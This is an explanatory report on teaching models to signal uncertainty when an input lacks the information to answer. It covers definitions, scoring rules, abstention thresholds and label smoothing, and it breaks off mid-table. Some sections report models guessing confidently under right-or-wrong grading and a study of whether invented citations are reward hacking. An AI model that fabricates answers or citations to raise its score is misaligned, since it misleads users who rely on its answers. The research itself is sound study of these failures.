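# Teaching models to express uncertainty on inputs that lack enough information to answer

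## What does it mean for an input to lack the information to answer?

Given the text "John was born in New York" and the question "Where did John marry?", a person would say that there is no way to tell, but a question-answering program may well answer "New York", the only place mentioned. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021), which gives this example, calls such questions competitive because the text contains something of the right type, here a place, that is not the answer.

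Machine-learning systems often make the mistake of answering questions like this confidently. Classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, do this, and so do language models, which write their answer as text. This is partly because of how people grade these systems. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

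Researchers have proposed many methods for training models to express uncertainty when an input lacks the information to answer. With any of these methods, a model may learn to respond to the missing information itself or to a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that happened to accompany missing information in the training data. Telling which it has learned requires a definition of missing information.

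### Counting the supported answers

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents an input as a pair x = (q, c), where q is a question and c is its context. F(c, q) is the set of answers to q that c supports. The input is answerable if this set has exactly one member, |F(c, q)| = 1, and under-specified otherwise. "Insufficient input" is a plainer name for the under-specified case.

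The sentence about John's birth supports no answer about his wedding, so the set of supported answers is empty. An input can also support more than one answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Ali lives in Paris" with the question of which country Ali lives in. France and the United States both fit, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the input also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, only France fits.

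A second definition starts from the answers that remain possible. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) treats a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and constraints that link them. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, where y is the number she has now, x₀ is the number she started with, and x₁ is the number she ate. We know that x₁ is 1, but x₀ is unknown, so y is too. On this approach, the question about John's wedding has thousands of candidate answers, whereas Gu and colleagues count none, but under both definitions it lacks the information needed to answer it.

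The variable-based version also makes it possible to count how many facts are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an animal-guessing game. A player who knows only that the animal can swim may be left with a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Three more facts are enough to separate all four: whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. Models tend to underestimate how many facts are missing. On logic problems that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

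Defining missing information by the number of supported answers is awkward in some cases. "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert", a question from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), has dozens of correct answers but lacks no information. The definition handles it only if all those answers are treated as equally good ways of meeting a single request. Joren and colleagues instead call a context sufficient when it allows some plausible answer, even a false one, which leads to a different result for certain ambiguous questions. If a context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, and the user asks what sport Mia plays, Joren and colleagues consider the context sufficient because it can answer whichever question the user meant. Under the definition used by Gu and colleagues, it is insufficient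 because it supports two answers. This stricter definition seems better for judging a model that replies "basketball", because the model has picked a Mia arbitrarily. A reply that covers both women would be acceptable under either definition.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, partly from memory. Whether answering from memory is a fault depends on the instructions. Remembered facts should count towards F, just as facts in the passage do, unless the user restricts the model to the passage.

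### Ignorance, difficulty and unfamiliarity

A model that never learned a fact has a different problem from a model whose input leaves the answer open. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their paper's first author, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. That question has exactly one answer, which the model lacked but a search engine might supply. If a user asks about "Mia" without saying which Mia, no search will reveal who they meant, and only the user can clarify. Goloburda and colleagues built their dataset around this difference. It contains 539 matched triplets, in which one version of a question has a unique answer and another omits the detail that made the answer unique. If a model doesn't know the answer to the first version, a good response is to look it up or decline, while a good response to the second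 is to ask for the missing detail.

Much of the recent progress that companies report concerns facts that models have not learned. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 51%, down from 92%. Of the questions a model could not answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed anyway. That is a large improvement, but the test does not measure how the model handles inputs that lack the necessary information, as in the example of John's wedding.

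A question can be difficult even when it contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The question itself contains the answer, one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Linguistics-olympiad puzzles are a harder case. Each contains every example a solver needs, yet GPT-5.4 got an average of only 43% of the answers exactly right on the 53 puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave it in *Load-Bearing Context*. A model may be right to be unsure about such a puzzle. But a stronger model would have less reason to be unsure, whereas no model, however strong, could work out when John married from when he was born.

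Finally, an input may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a source unlike the training data. Whether an input is familiar does not determine whether it contains the answer. A model trained on encyclopedia articles may fail to find the port in a shipping contract that states it plainly, and an encyclopedia article may lack the date the reader wants. Sulem and colleagues therefore separate their subject from work on unfamiliar inputs, which trains systems to abstain when they would probably be wrong, whether or not the text contains the answer. Sulem and colleagues cite evidence that such systems do not identify unanswerable questions.

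Some similar cases are harder to exclude. If the passage reads "John never married", the question of where he married rests on a false premise. The set F is empty, but no information is missing, and the right reply is a correction. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets, separate false premises from what they call underspecified context. Their useful test is whether more context would make the question answerable. False-premise questions fail this test, and so do questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", which Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) quote from an older dataset in *Knowing When Not to Answer*.

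Li and colleagues call a question ambiguous when it has several readings and each has an answer, which falls under |F| > 1. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes to make ambiguity relative to the model, because larger models find more of the valid answers to a question. This is informative as a measure of models, but it would be an odd definition of insufficiency, since the input would count as sufficient to determine Ali's country for a small model that knew of only one Paris.

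### How a model expresses uncertainty

A classifier computes a score z for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier with three labels and no fourth option can express uncertainty only by spreading probability across the labels, at most evenly, with a third on each. Entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, measures the spread. It is 0 when one label has probability 1, about 0.83 for the three probabilities above, and 1.10 when each label has a third.

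Training normally discourages models from expressing uncertainty. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability the model gives the correct label, so it is 0.41 at a probability of 0.67 and 2.41 at 0.09. It reaches zero only when the model is completely certain of that label, so each example with a single label pushes the model towards certainty, whether or not the input contains any grounds for it. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) shows a possible result. On documents without the relevant evidence, a text classifier had a mean confidence of 0.57, and two fine-tuned versions reached 0.67 and 0.83, though a uniform guess over the same questions would have been right 27% of the time. On a three-way sentiment question, the classifier gave the same answer for 90.7% of these documents.

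One can ask a language model the same question repeatedly and use entropy to measure how much its replies vary. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) did this with gpt-4o-mini, a fairly old model by now. When given the relevant passage, the model always gave the theme of Super Bowl 50 as "Golden anniversary", so the entropy was zero. Without the passage, it gave four different themes in five replies, and the entropy rose to 1.33. But when asked "What does AFC stand for?" without the passage, the model always answered Asian Football Confederation instead of American Football Conference, and the entropy was again zero. Entropy can therefore be low even when the passage is missing and the answer is wrong, as happened on 41 of 400 questions.

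A model can also express uncertainty through a dedicated token. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) add an "I don't know" token to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to shift probability onto it when its prediction would otherwise be wrong. More often, models express uncertainty in words. Abstention is the general term for a response that declines to commit to an answer, but some definitions are broader than others. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, include caveats and partial answers.

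Words allow finer distinctions than a probability does. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort responses to a missing premise into five kinds. If the problem doesn't say how many eggs Janet started with, a model can make up a number without saying so, state that it is assuming a dozen and answer eleven, decline to answer, answer "x − 1, where x is the number she started with", or ask how many there were. A model may also recognize that information is missing without showing it in its response. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer them. Reasoning models can similarly detect that a premise is missing and still answer, which Gu and colleagues call the detection-to-abstention gap.

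This report uses two standard ways of judging expressed confidence, calibration and selective prediction. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right when it answers all of them, and a threshold leaves 70 answers, of which 63 are right. The threshold reduces the error rate among answers from 25% to 10% but leaves 30 questions unanswered.

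Neither calibration nor selective prediction tests for missing information. A model that is always right on complete inputs and right half the time on insufficient ones will be right 75% of the time on an equal mix. If it states 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which inputs were insufficient. Selective prediction has a related problem because it uses one score for every kind of doubt. Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 ways of computing such a score, on a scale where 0 is random ordering and 1 is ideal. All 16 did worse on a mix of well-formed and underspecified questions than on well-formed questions alone, and the method that had been best fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

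### The two-sided criterion

A model should be sensitive to missing information, meaning that its uncertainty rises when decisive material is removed but not when irrelevant material is removed in the same way. Consider the passage "John was born in New York. He married in Boston. He taught school chemistry." If the question is where John married, the second sentence is decisive and the third is irrelevant. Both are four words long, so deleting one or the other produces a matched deletion pair. If U is any measure of uncertainty and x is the full input, the criterion requires U(x without the wedding) > U(x) and U(x without the chemistry) ≤ U(x), allowing for noise.

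*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes one procedure for deciding which information a word problem needs. The procedure removes a sentence that contains a number, asks a language model whether the problem is still solvable, and labels the sentence essential if it isn't and redundant if it is. The label's accuracy therefore depends on the model's judgement.

Van Buuren's own standard, that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information, covers only the first half. A model that became less certain whenever its passage got shorter would meet that standard but fail the second half.

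Evidence suggests that current models do not reliably meet the criterion. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted either a key sentence from a passage or an equally long sentence that did not matter. In 63–78% of pairs, the model's answer stayed the same both times. Some of those answers may have been recoverable from the remaining text or from memory, so the figure is not a failure rate, but it does mean that the answer alone seldom shows that information is missing. Majmudar and Filatova removed from each olympiad puzzle either an example that at least one question appeared to need or an example chosen at random, and told the models to abstain where information was lacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 newly abstained on 11 puzzles after the targeted deletions and on 10 after the random ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random deletions sometimes remove a needed example too.

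A model can score highly on a benchmark yet fail both to answer when a passage has enough information and to abstain when it doesn't. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and its builders have replaced the decisive sentence in half of the passages with "text missing". A model trained on similar data learns to abstain whenever it sees those words, and scores 100%. If "text missing" replaces the chemistry sentence instead, the model abstains even though the sentence about the wedding in Boston is still there, which is over-abstention. If the wedding sentence is deleted without a mark, the model answers "New York" even though the passage no longer has the information needed to answer.

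Real datasets contain subtler versions of the same cue. Kirichenko and colleagues made arithmetic problems unanswerable by cutting everything before the final question, which left them much shorter than the answerable ones. Kamiński and colleagues tested a classifier that uses only which words a question contains. On two datasets that mix ordinary factual questions with questions nobody can answer, it separated the two kinds with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.24 and 0.48 on two other datasets, built from minimally different answerable and unanswerable versions of the same problem.

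## What should a model output when information is missing?

Under the two-sided criterion, a model should become less certain when its input no longer contains information needed to answer. The criterion does not specify how uncertain the model should become or when it should stop answering.

### The best forecast on a partial input

Suppose a classifier sorts emails to a shop into complaints and enquiries. A fault has deleted the body of one email, leaving only the subject line "My order". Complaints made up 80% of past emails with that subject line. What probabilities should the classifier give?

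Under cross-entropy, also called log loss, a classifier that gives "complaint" a probability q pays −ln q in 80% of such cases and −ln(1 − q) in the other 20%. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.8, so that forecast has the lowest average loss. Here are the losses for three forecasts, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

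| Forecast (complaint/enquiry) | Loss if complaint | Loss if enquiry | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99/0.01 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.929 |
| 0.80/0.20 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 0.50/0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The near-certain forecast has the lowest loss when the email is a complaint, but it is occasionally wrong, and its loss is then so large that it has the highest average loss. The uniform forecast avoids those large losses, but its average loss is 0.193 nats higher than necessary.

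The same holds for any number of labels. If the true probabilities are p_k and the forecast is q_k, the average loss is

−Σ p_k ln q_k = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k).

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which no forecaster can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best forecast on a partial input is therefore p(y | x_s), the probability of each answer y given the visible part of the input, x_s.

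This forecast is uniform only when the visible part leaves every answer equally likely, which even an empty input usually doesn't do. If 70% of the shop's emails are complaints, the best forecast for a blank email is 0.7 for "complaint" and 0.3 for "not a complaint". *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) argues that the overall distribution of labels is the natural baseline for a forecaster that ignores its input.

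The conditional forecast mostly fits the two-sided criterion. Deleting irrelevant information leaves p(y | x_s) unchanged, and deleting decisive information raises its entropy on average, but not in every case. Suppose 99% of a hospital's chest scans are healthy, and one scan shows a kind of shadow that is cancer half the time. Deleting that scan changes the best forecast from 0.5/0.5 to 0.99/0.01, which is far more confident. A test based on matched deletion pairs should therefore average over many pairs.

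### Learning the forecast from masked inputs

One way to train a model towards p(y | x_s) is to hide random parts of each training input and keep the true label. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a short proof that this works in principle for models that cut an image into patches. The training procedure keeps a random number of randomly chosen patches and applies cross-entropy with the image's original label. Many images can share the same visible patches, and their labels follow p(y | x_s). The average loss for those patches is therefore the expression above, which p(y | x_s) minimizes.

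Training does not require anyone to mark which patches were decisive. If the hidden patches were irrelevant, the label is as predictable as before, and training rewards the model for staying confident. If they were decisive, inputs that look alike have different labels, and the model can keep its loss down only by spreading its probability across more of those labels.

In a variant from the same paper, a copy of a trained model learns to match the original's predictions while seeing only part of the image. The ideal copy outputs the average of the original's predictions over everything the hidden part might have contained. This average equals p(y | x_s) if the original was ideal. If the original was overconfident on complete images, the copy will inherit some of that overconfidence.

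The proof assumes that the choice of what to hide carries no information about the label. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that choosing the masks independently of the input is enough to ensure this. If someone covered tumours and left healthy scans unmasked, a model could diagnose cancer from the presence of a mask. The value used to replace hidden data also matters. If a zero replaces a patient's missing number of past admissions, the model can't tell a missing record from a patient who was never admitted.

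Even with well-chosen masks, the accuracy of a model's forecasts depends on how well its training data matches the inputs it receives. A classifier trained on the first shop's emails would give poor forecasts at a shop where 40% of "My order" emails are complaints.

### Should the target be uniform instead?

Some methods replace the true label with a uniform target when the input is damaged. VisFIS, a training method for questions about images, does this for images with their important regions removed. With K labels, the average loss is −Σ (1/K) ln q_k, which is lowest when every q_k is 1/K, regardless of which labels actually occur with the visible part. For the "My order" email, such a method trains the classifier to output 0.5/0.5.

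One argument for a uniform forecast is caution. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid analyse a game in which a forecaster picks probabilities and Nature then picks the true distribution to maximise the loss. If Nature can pick any distribution, the uniform forecast has the smallest worst-case loss. With two labels, its loss is 0.693 nats whatever happens, whereas the loss for a 0.8/0.2 forecast is 1.609 nats if every such email turns out to be an enquiry. *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) similarly argues for using a uniform distribution to approximate an unknown one that may vary between applications.

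The guarantee changes once the forecaster knows something about the probabilities. If the shop is sure that at least 70% of "My order" emails are complaints, the safest forecast is 0.7/0.3, whose average loss can't exceed 0.611. In general, the safest forecast is the distribution with the highest entropy among those still possible. A large training set rules out many distributions, so caution alone justifies a uniform target only if the training data are a poor guide to the inputs the model will receive.

 

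A stronger argument is that users can be wrong about what an answer is based on. People who ask about an image expect the answer to come from the image, but models can often answer without it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on image benchmarks with the images removed, and every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites a frontier model that got three out of four questions right without an image. Some of this is luck on multiple-choice questions, but the wording of a question evidently narrows down the answer a great deal. A model that gives the most likely diagnosis for a blank scan may be well calibrated, but a doctor would wrongly assume that the diagnosis was based on the scan.

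A uniform target would suppress such answers, but it would also discard information, so the shop could no longer send its "My order" emails to the complaints desk first. It also depends on an arbitrary division of the labels. If the shop splits enquiries into deliveries and returns, the uniform probability of a complaint falls from a half to a third, even though the email is the same. Finally, a forecast of 0.5/0.5 could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none.

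The designer must also choose which inputs get the uniform target. If every masked input gets it, including those with only irrelevant parts hidden, the model learns to be unsure whenever it sees a mask, whether or not the hidden part matters. Training on true labels avoids this problem because they show how much each deletion mattered.

The conditional forecast therefore seems the better target for a classifier whose probabilities feed into a later decision. For the doctor's problem, the model needs a way to decline that is separate from its probabilities. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains models on each question with its proper image and with blank or wrong images, for which the model should decline. Across 15 training runs, the rate of answers without valid evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models also declined some questions whose images were valid.

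### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p expects

p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + λ) > λ, so answering pays when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. The threshold rises to 1/2 when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains (λ = 1), and to 3/4 when it loses three times as many (λ = 3).

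*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses this scoring, and other papers use rescaled versions of it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold τ and awards 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one. At τ = 0.75, these scores are 0.25 and −0.75, which are the λ = 3 scores divided by four. The American SAT exam used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.2, the chance of guessing right among five options.

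The threshold is another reason to prefer honest probabilities to uniform ones. With a forecast of 0.8 for "complaint", the shop can answer at λ = 3, gaining 0.2 points on average, and abstain at λ = 9, where the threshold is 0.9. A classifier trained to report 0.5 would abstain in both cases. If mistakes are serious, the shop can raise λ without distorting the forecast.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

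Most benchmarks set λ to zero, which is central to the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and abstaining never earns a point.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers judge the result mainly by benchmarks that give no credit for doing so. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai's team examined gave none. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a passable answer with factual errors.

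Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the effect with two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy. But if a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, o4-mini would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. A model that always abstained would score higher than both, at 0.

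Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when they are. When told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%. They also tried to reduce errors on four leading models by asking each question twice and having the model abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

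Models don't reliably follow the threshold just because they are told the penalty. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each still scored below zero without the extra check. Mohamadi and colleagues found that 11 frontier models responded even less when told about penalties of up to 100 on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to adapt to a threshold stated in the prompt.

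*Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post that covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, raises a good objection. If developers train models to maximize benchmark scores, why have hallucinations become rarer in leading models while those scores kept rising? GPT-5-mini's developer, for example, released it even though abstaining lowers its accuracy. Grading evidently creates pressure to guess, but developers can resist it. The post also suggests that hallucinations may persist because human raters and reward models can't recognize every falsehood, so they may reward a plausible one over "I don't know". Changing how benchmarks score abstention would not fix that.

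In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to determine whether models invent citations because training rewards it or because they can't recall real ones. The study asked models for citations to well-known works, real but obscure works, and works that don't exist. A model that invents citations only because it can't recall real ones should do so about equally for obscure and nonexistent works. Training after the text-prediction stage raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, which fits the reward explanation. But the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to fabricate would be strongest, and models that had only learned to follow instructions might produce the same results. Naboulsi notes that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

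### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold is useful only if the model has a good estimate of p. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence does not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. For one DeepSeek configuration, the average confidence was nearly the same for both. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to estimate whether a model's answers were right. On the trivia dataset used for training, the model answered more questions and made fewer errors with this component than with a simpler confidence filter. On a second dataset, the model with this component still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

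Even a perfect estimate of p would not show why p is low. A model may be 50% sure because it half remembers a birthday, or because the user asked about "Mia" and there are two people with that name. The threshold treats these cases alike, though they call for different responses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their 2025 paper. Their definition of an error excludes cases that depend on something outside the prompt, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. All of Terven and colleagues' questions have answers, so their results concern only uncertainty that comes from the model's own inability to answer.

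Adding a fourth option, asking, would separate the two cases. Suppose the scoring deducts 0.1 points for asking the user a question. For Mia, asking almost always leads to a correct answer, so it scores about 0.9, while asking a user for the birthday they wanted to know gains nothing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models and found that they asked for clarification on only 33.7% of questions that didn't identify what they were about. The models answered the rest, and their wording gave little warning of errors. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to clear ones.

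The threshold can also favour answering when the decisive information is missing. A model that correctly answers three quarters of questions about blank images gains an average of half a point per answer at λ = 1. Raising λ above 3 would make it decline those questions, but it would also decline questions about visible images when it was 70% sure. No single penalty can make the model decline the first group and still answer the second. Doing both requires scoring that counts any answer to an insufficient input as a mistake, even when the answer is right.

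## Does label smoothing make a model notice missing information?

Label smoothing is a common way to make a classifier less confident. It takes a little probability from the correct answer in each training label and shares it among all possible answers. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for image recognition in 2016, and many standard training recipes now include it, mainly because it improves accuracy.

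With K possible labels, an ordinary training target y gives the correct label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Label smoothing replaces y with

s_k = (1 − α)y_k + α/K,

where α sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, and each of the other nine gets 0.01. Ordinary labels push a model towards complete certainty, but under the smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the correct label's score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and a larger gap makes the loss worse.

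### One target for every input

The smoothed target for an input depends only on its label. Suppose a training set contains two photos labeled "cat", one sharp and one taken in such darkness that it is completely black. The target for "cat" is 0.91 for both photos, so it gives the model no direct information about which one lacks enough detail to identify a cat.

A model trained with label smoothing can still learn to be unsure about black photos because their labels vary, but it would learn this without smoothing too. Smoothing only changes the best forecast from p_k to (1 − α)p_k + α/K. For the shop that sorts emails into complaints and enquiries, α = 0.1 would lower the best forecast of "complaint" from 1 to 0.95 for an unmistakable complaint, from 0.80 to 0.77 for the "My order" email, and from 0.70 to 0.68 for a blank one. The emails keep the same ranking, but their forecasts move closer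 together and become slightly wrong.

Smoothing also spreads the extra probability evenly across classes, whether or not they are plausible. If a photo of a BMW doesn't show the car's badge, Audi might also be a reasonable answer, but the smoothed target gives "carrot" as much probability as "Audi". Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that smoothing makes a network lose information about how examples of one class resemble those of another. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) instead trains language models on soft targets that depend on the context. After "The student did well in", for example, several next words are reasonable, and the target can divide the probability among them. Other methods keep the uniform target but use it only for certain inputs, such as damaged images or examples from another dataset.

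### The confidence penalty

A close relative of label smoothing is the confidence penalty, which Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) tested in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. It keeps the ordinary label but subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss:

L = −ln q_y − βH(q),

where q_y is the probability that the model gives the correct label and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods pull the output q towards the uniform distribution u. Label smoothing does this by adding a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(u‖q) to the loss, while the confidence penalty in effect adds a multiple of KL(q‖u), which equals ln K − H(q).

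The order matters because KL(u‖q) grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero, whereas KL(q‖u) can't exceed ln K. With ten classes and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct label has a probability of about 0.9996, so the penalty is far milder than smoothing with α = 0.1. With β = 1, that probability falls to about 0.48. Pereyra and colleagues found that β = 0.1 worked best on small photos (CIFAR-10) and β = 1 on handwritten digits.

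On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the error rate from 7.04% to 6.77%, and label smoothing reduced it to 6.89%. On a speech-recognition test, smoothing did better, reducing the error rate from 23.2% to 21.6%, compared with 22.0% for the penalty. Unlike the smoothed target, the penalty varies with the model's output, but it is the same for a confident answer based on a clear photo as for an equally confident guess about a completely black photo.

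### Effects on accuracy and calibration

Label smoothing does improve classifiers in other ways. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, from 76.4% to 76.9% for a standard network, ResNet-50, and from 74.4% to 76.1% for another network, DeiT-Small.

Label smoothing often improves calibration too. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing reduced this error from 0.260 to 0.158 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

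Fine-tuning language models to follow instructions often makes them overconfident, and label smoothing can prevent much of this. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned small open models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With smoothing at α = 0.1, Mistral-7B's calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.028 on one training set, and Gemma2-2B's fell from 0.341 to 0.020. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in both cases. The benefit was much smaller for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that small models with large vocabularies can't concentrate their probability as sharply, so they have less overconfidence to correct.

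*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 42 languages. On one training set, smoothing reduced Gemma2-2B's calibration error from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. The average entropy of its answers rose from 0.95 to 1.67 bits, out of a possible 2. This is an improvement for a model that is usually wrong. But the questions were ordinary exam questions, so the rise shows that the model became less certain in general, not that it detected missing information.

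Label smoothing doesn't teach a language model to abstain in words. During fine-tuning, it spreads a fraction α of the target probability evenly over every token in the vocabulary. Gemma2-2B has about 256,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1, each gets an extra 0.0000004 or so. The first token of "I don't know" gets the same extra amount as any other, even if the prompt lacks the answer.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

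Better calibration can go with a worse ranking of answerable and insufficient inputs. Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 insufficient ones, of which it gets 50 right by guessing. Its overall accuracy is 70%. Here are two possible sets of confidence levels, with calibration error calculated using bins 0.1 wide:

| | Confidence if answerable | Confidence if insufficient | Calibration error | Errors in the 100 most confident answers |
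|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 10 |
| Version B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 50 |

Version A is badly overconfident, but a confidence threshold of 0.97 would perfectly separate the questions that have enough information from those that don't. Version B is more confident on the questions that lack information, so if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, it would answer those and decline the rest. It still looks almost perfectly calibrated because its average confidence of 0.72 is close to its accuracy of 70%.

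A common measure of ranking is AUROC, which *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the chance that a random correct answer has lower uncertainty than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC can also compare answerable questions with insufficient ones, which gives 1 for version A and 0 for version B. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones gives 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B, because some guesses are right and some answerable questions are hard. Most research on label smoothing compares correct and wrong answers, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models notice missing information.

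Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction. Rescaling all the confidence levels without changing their order may improve calibration, but a model that answers a fixed share of inputs will still answer the same ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) confirmed that this largely holds in practice. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number and can change the order only slightly, improved calibration on an image benchmark but did little for selective prediction. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more because it changed the order.

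### Smoothing and selective prediction

Label smoothing can make a model worse at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third to label each pixel in photos of streets, changing only the smoothing strength α between runs. Smoothing sometimes reduced the error rate when the models answered everything. But when they could decline the inputs they were least sure about, the smoothed models made more errors on the rest, and stronger smoothing made this worse. To keep errors on ImageNet below 1%, the smoothed models had to decline almost every image.

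The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and looked at the 10% of images on which ResNet-50 was most confident:

| α | Errors on photos | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
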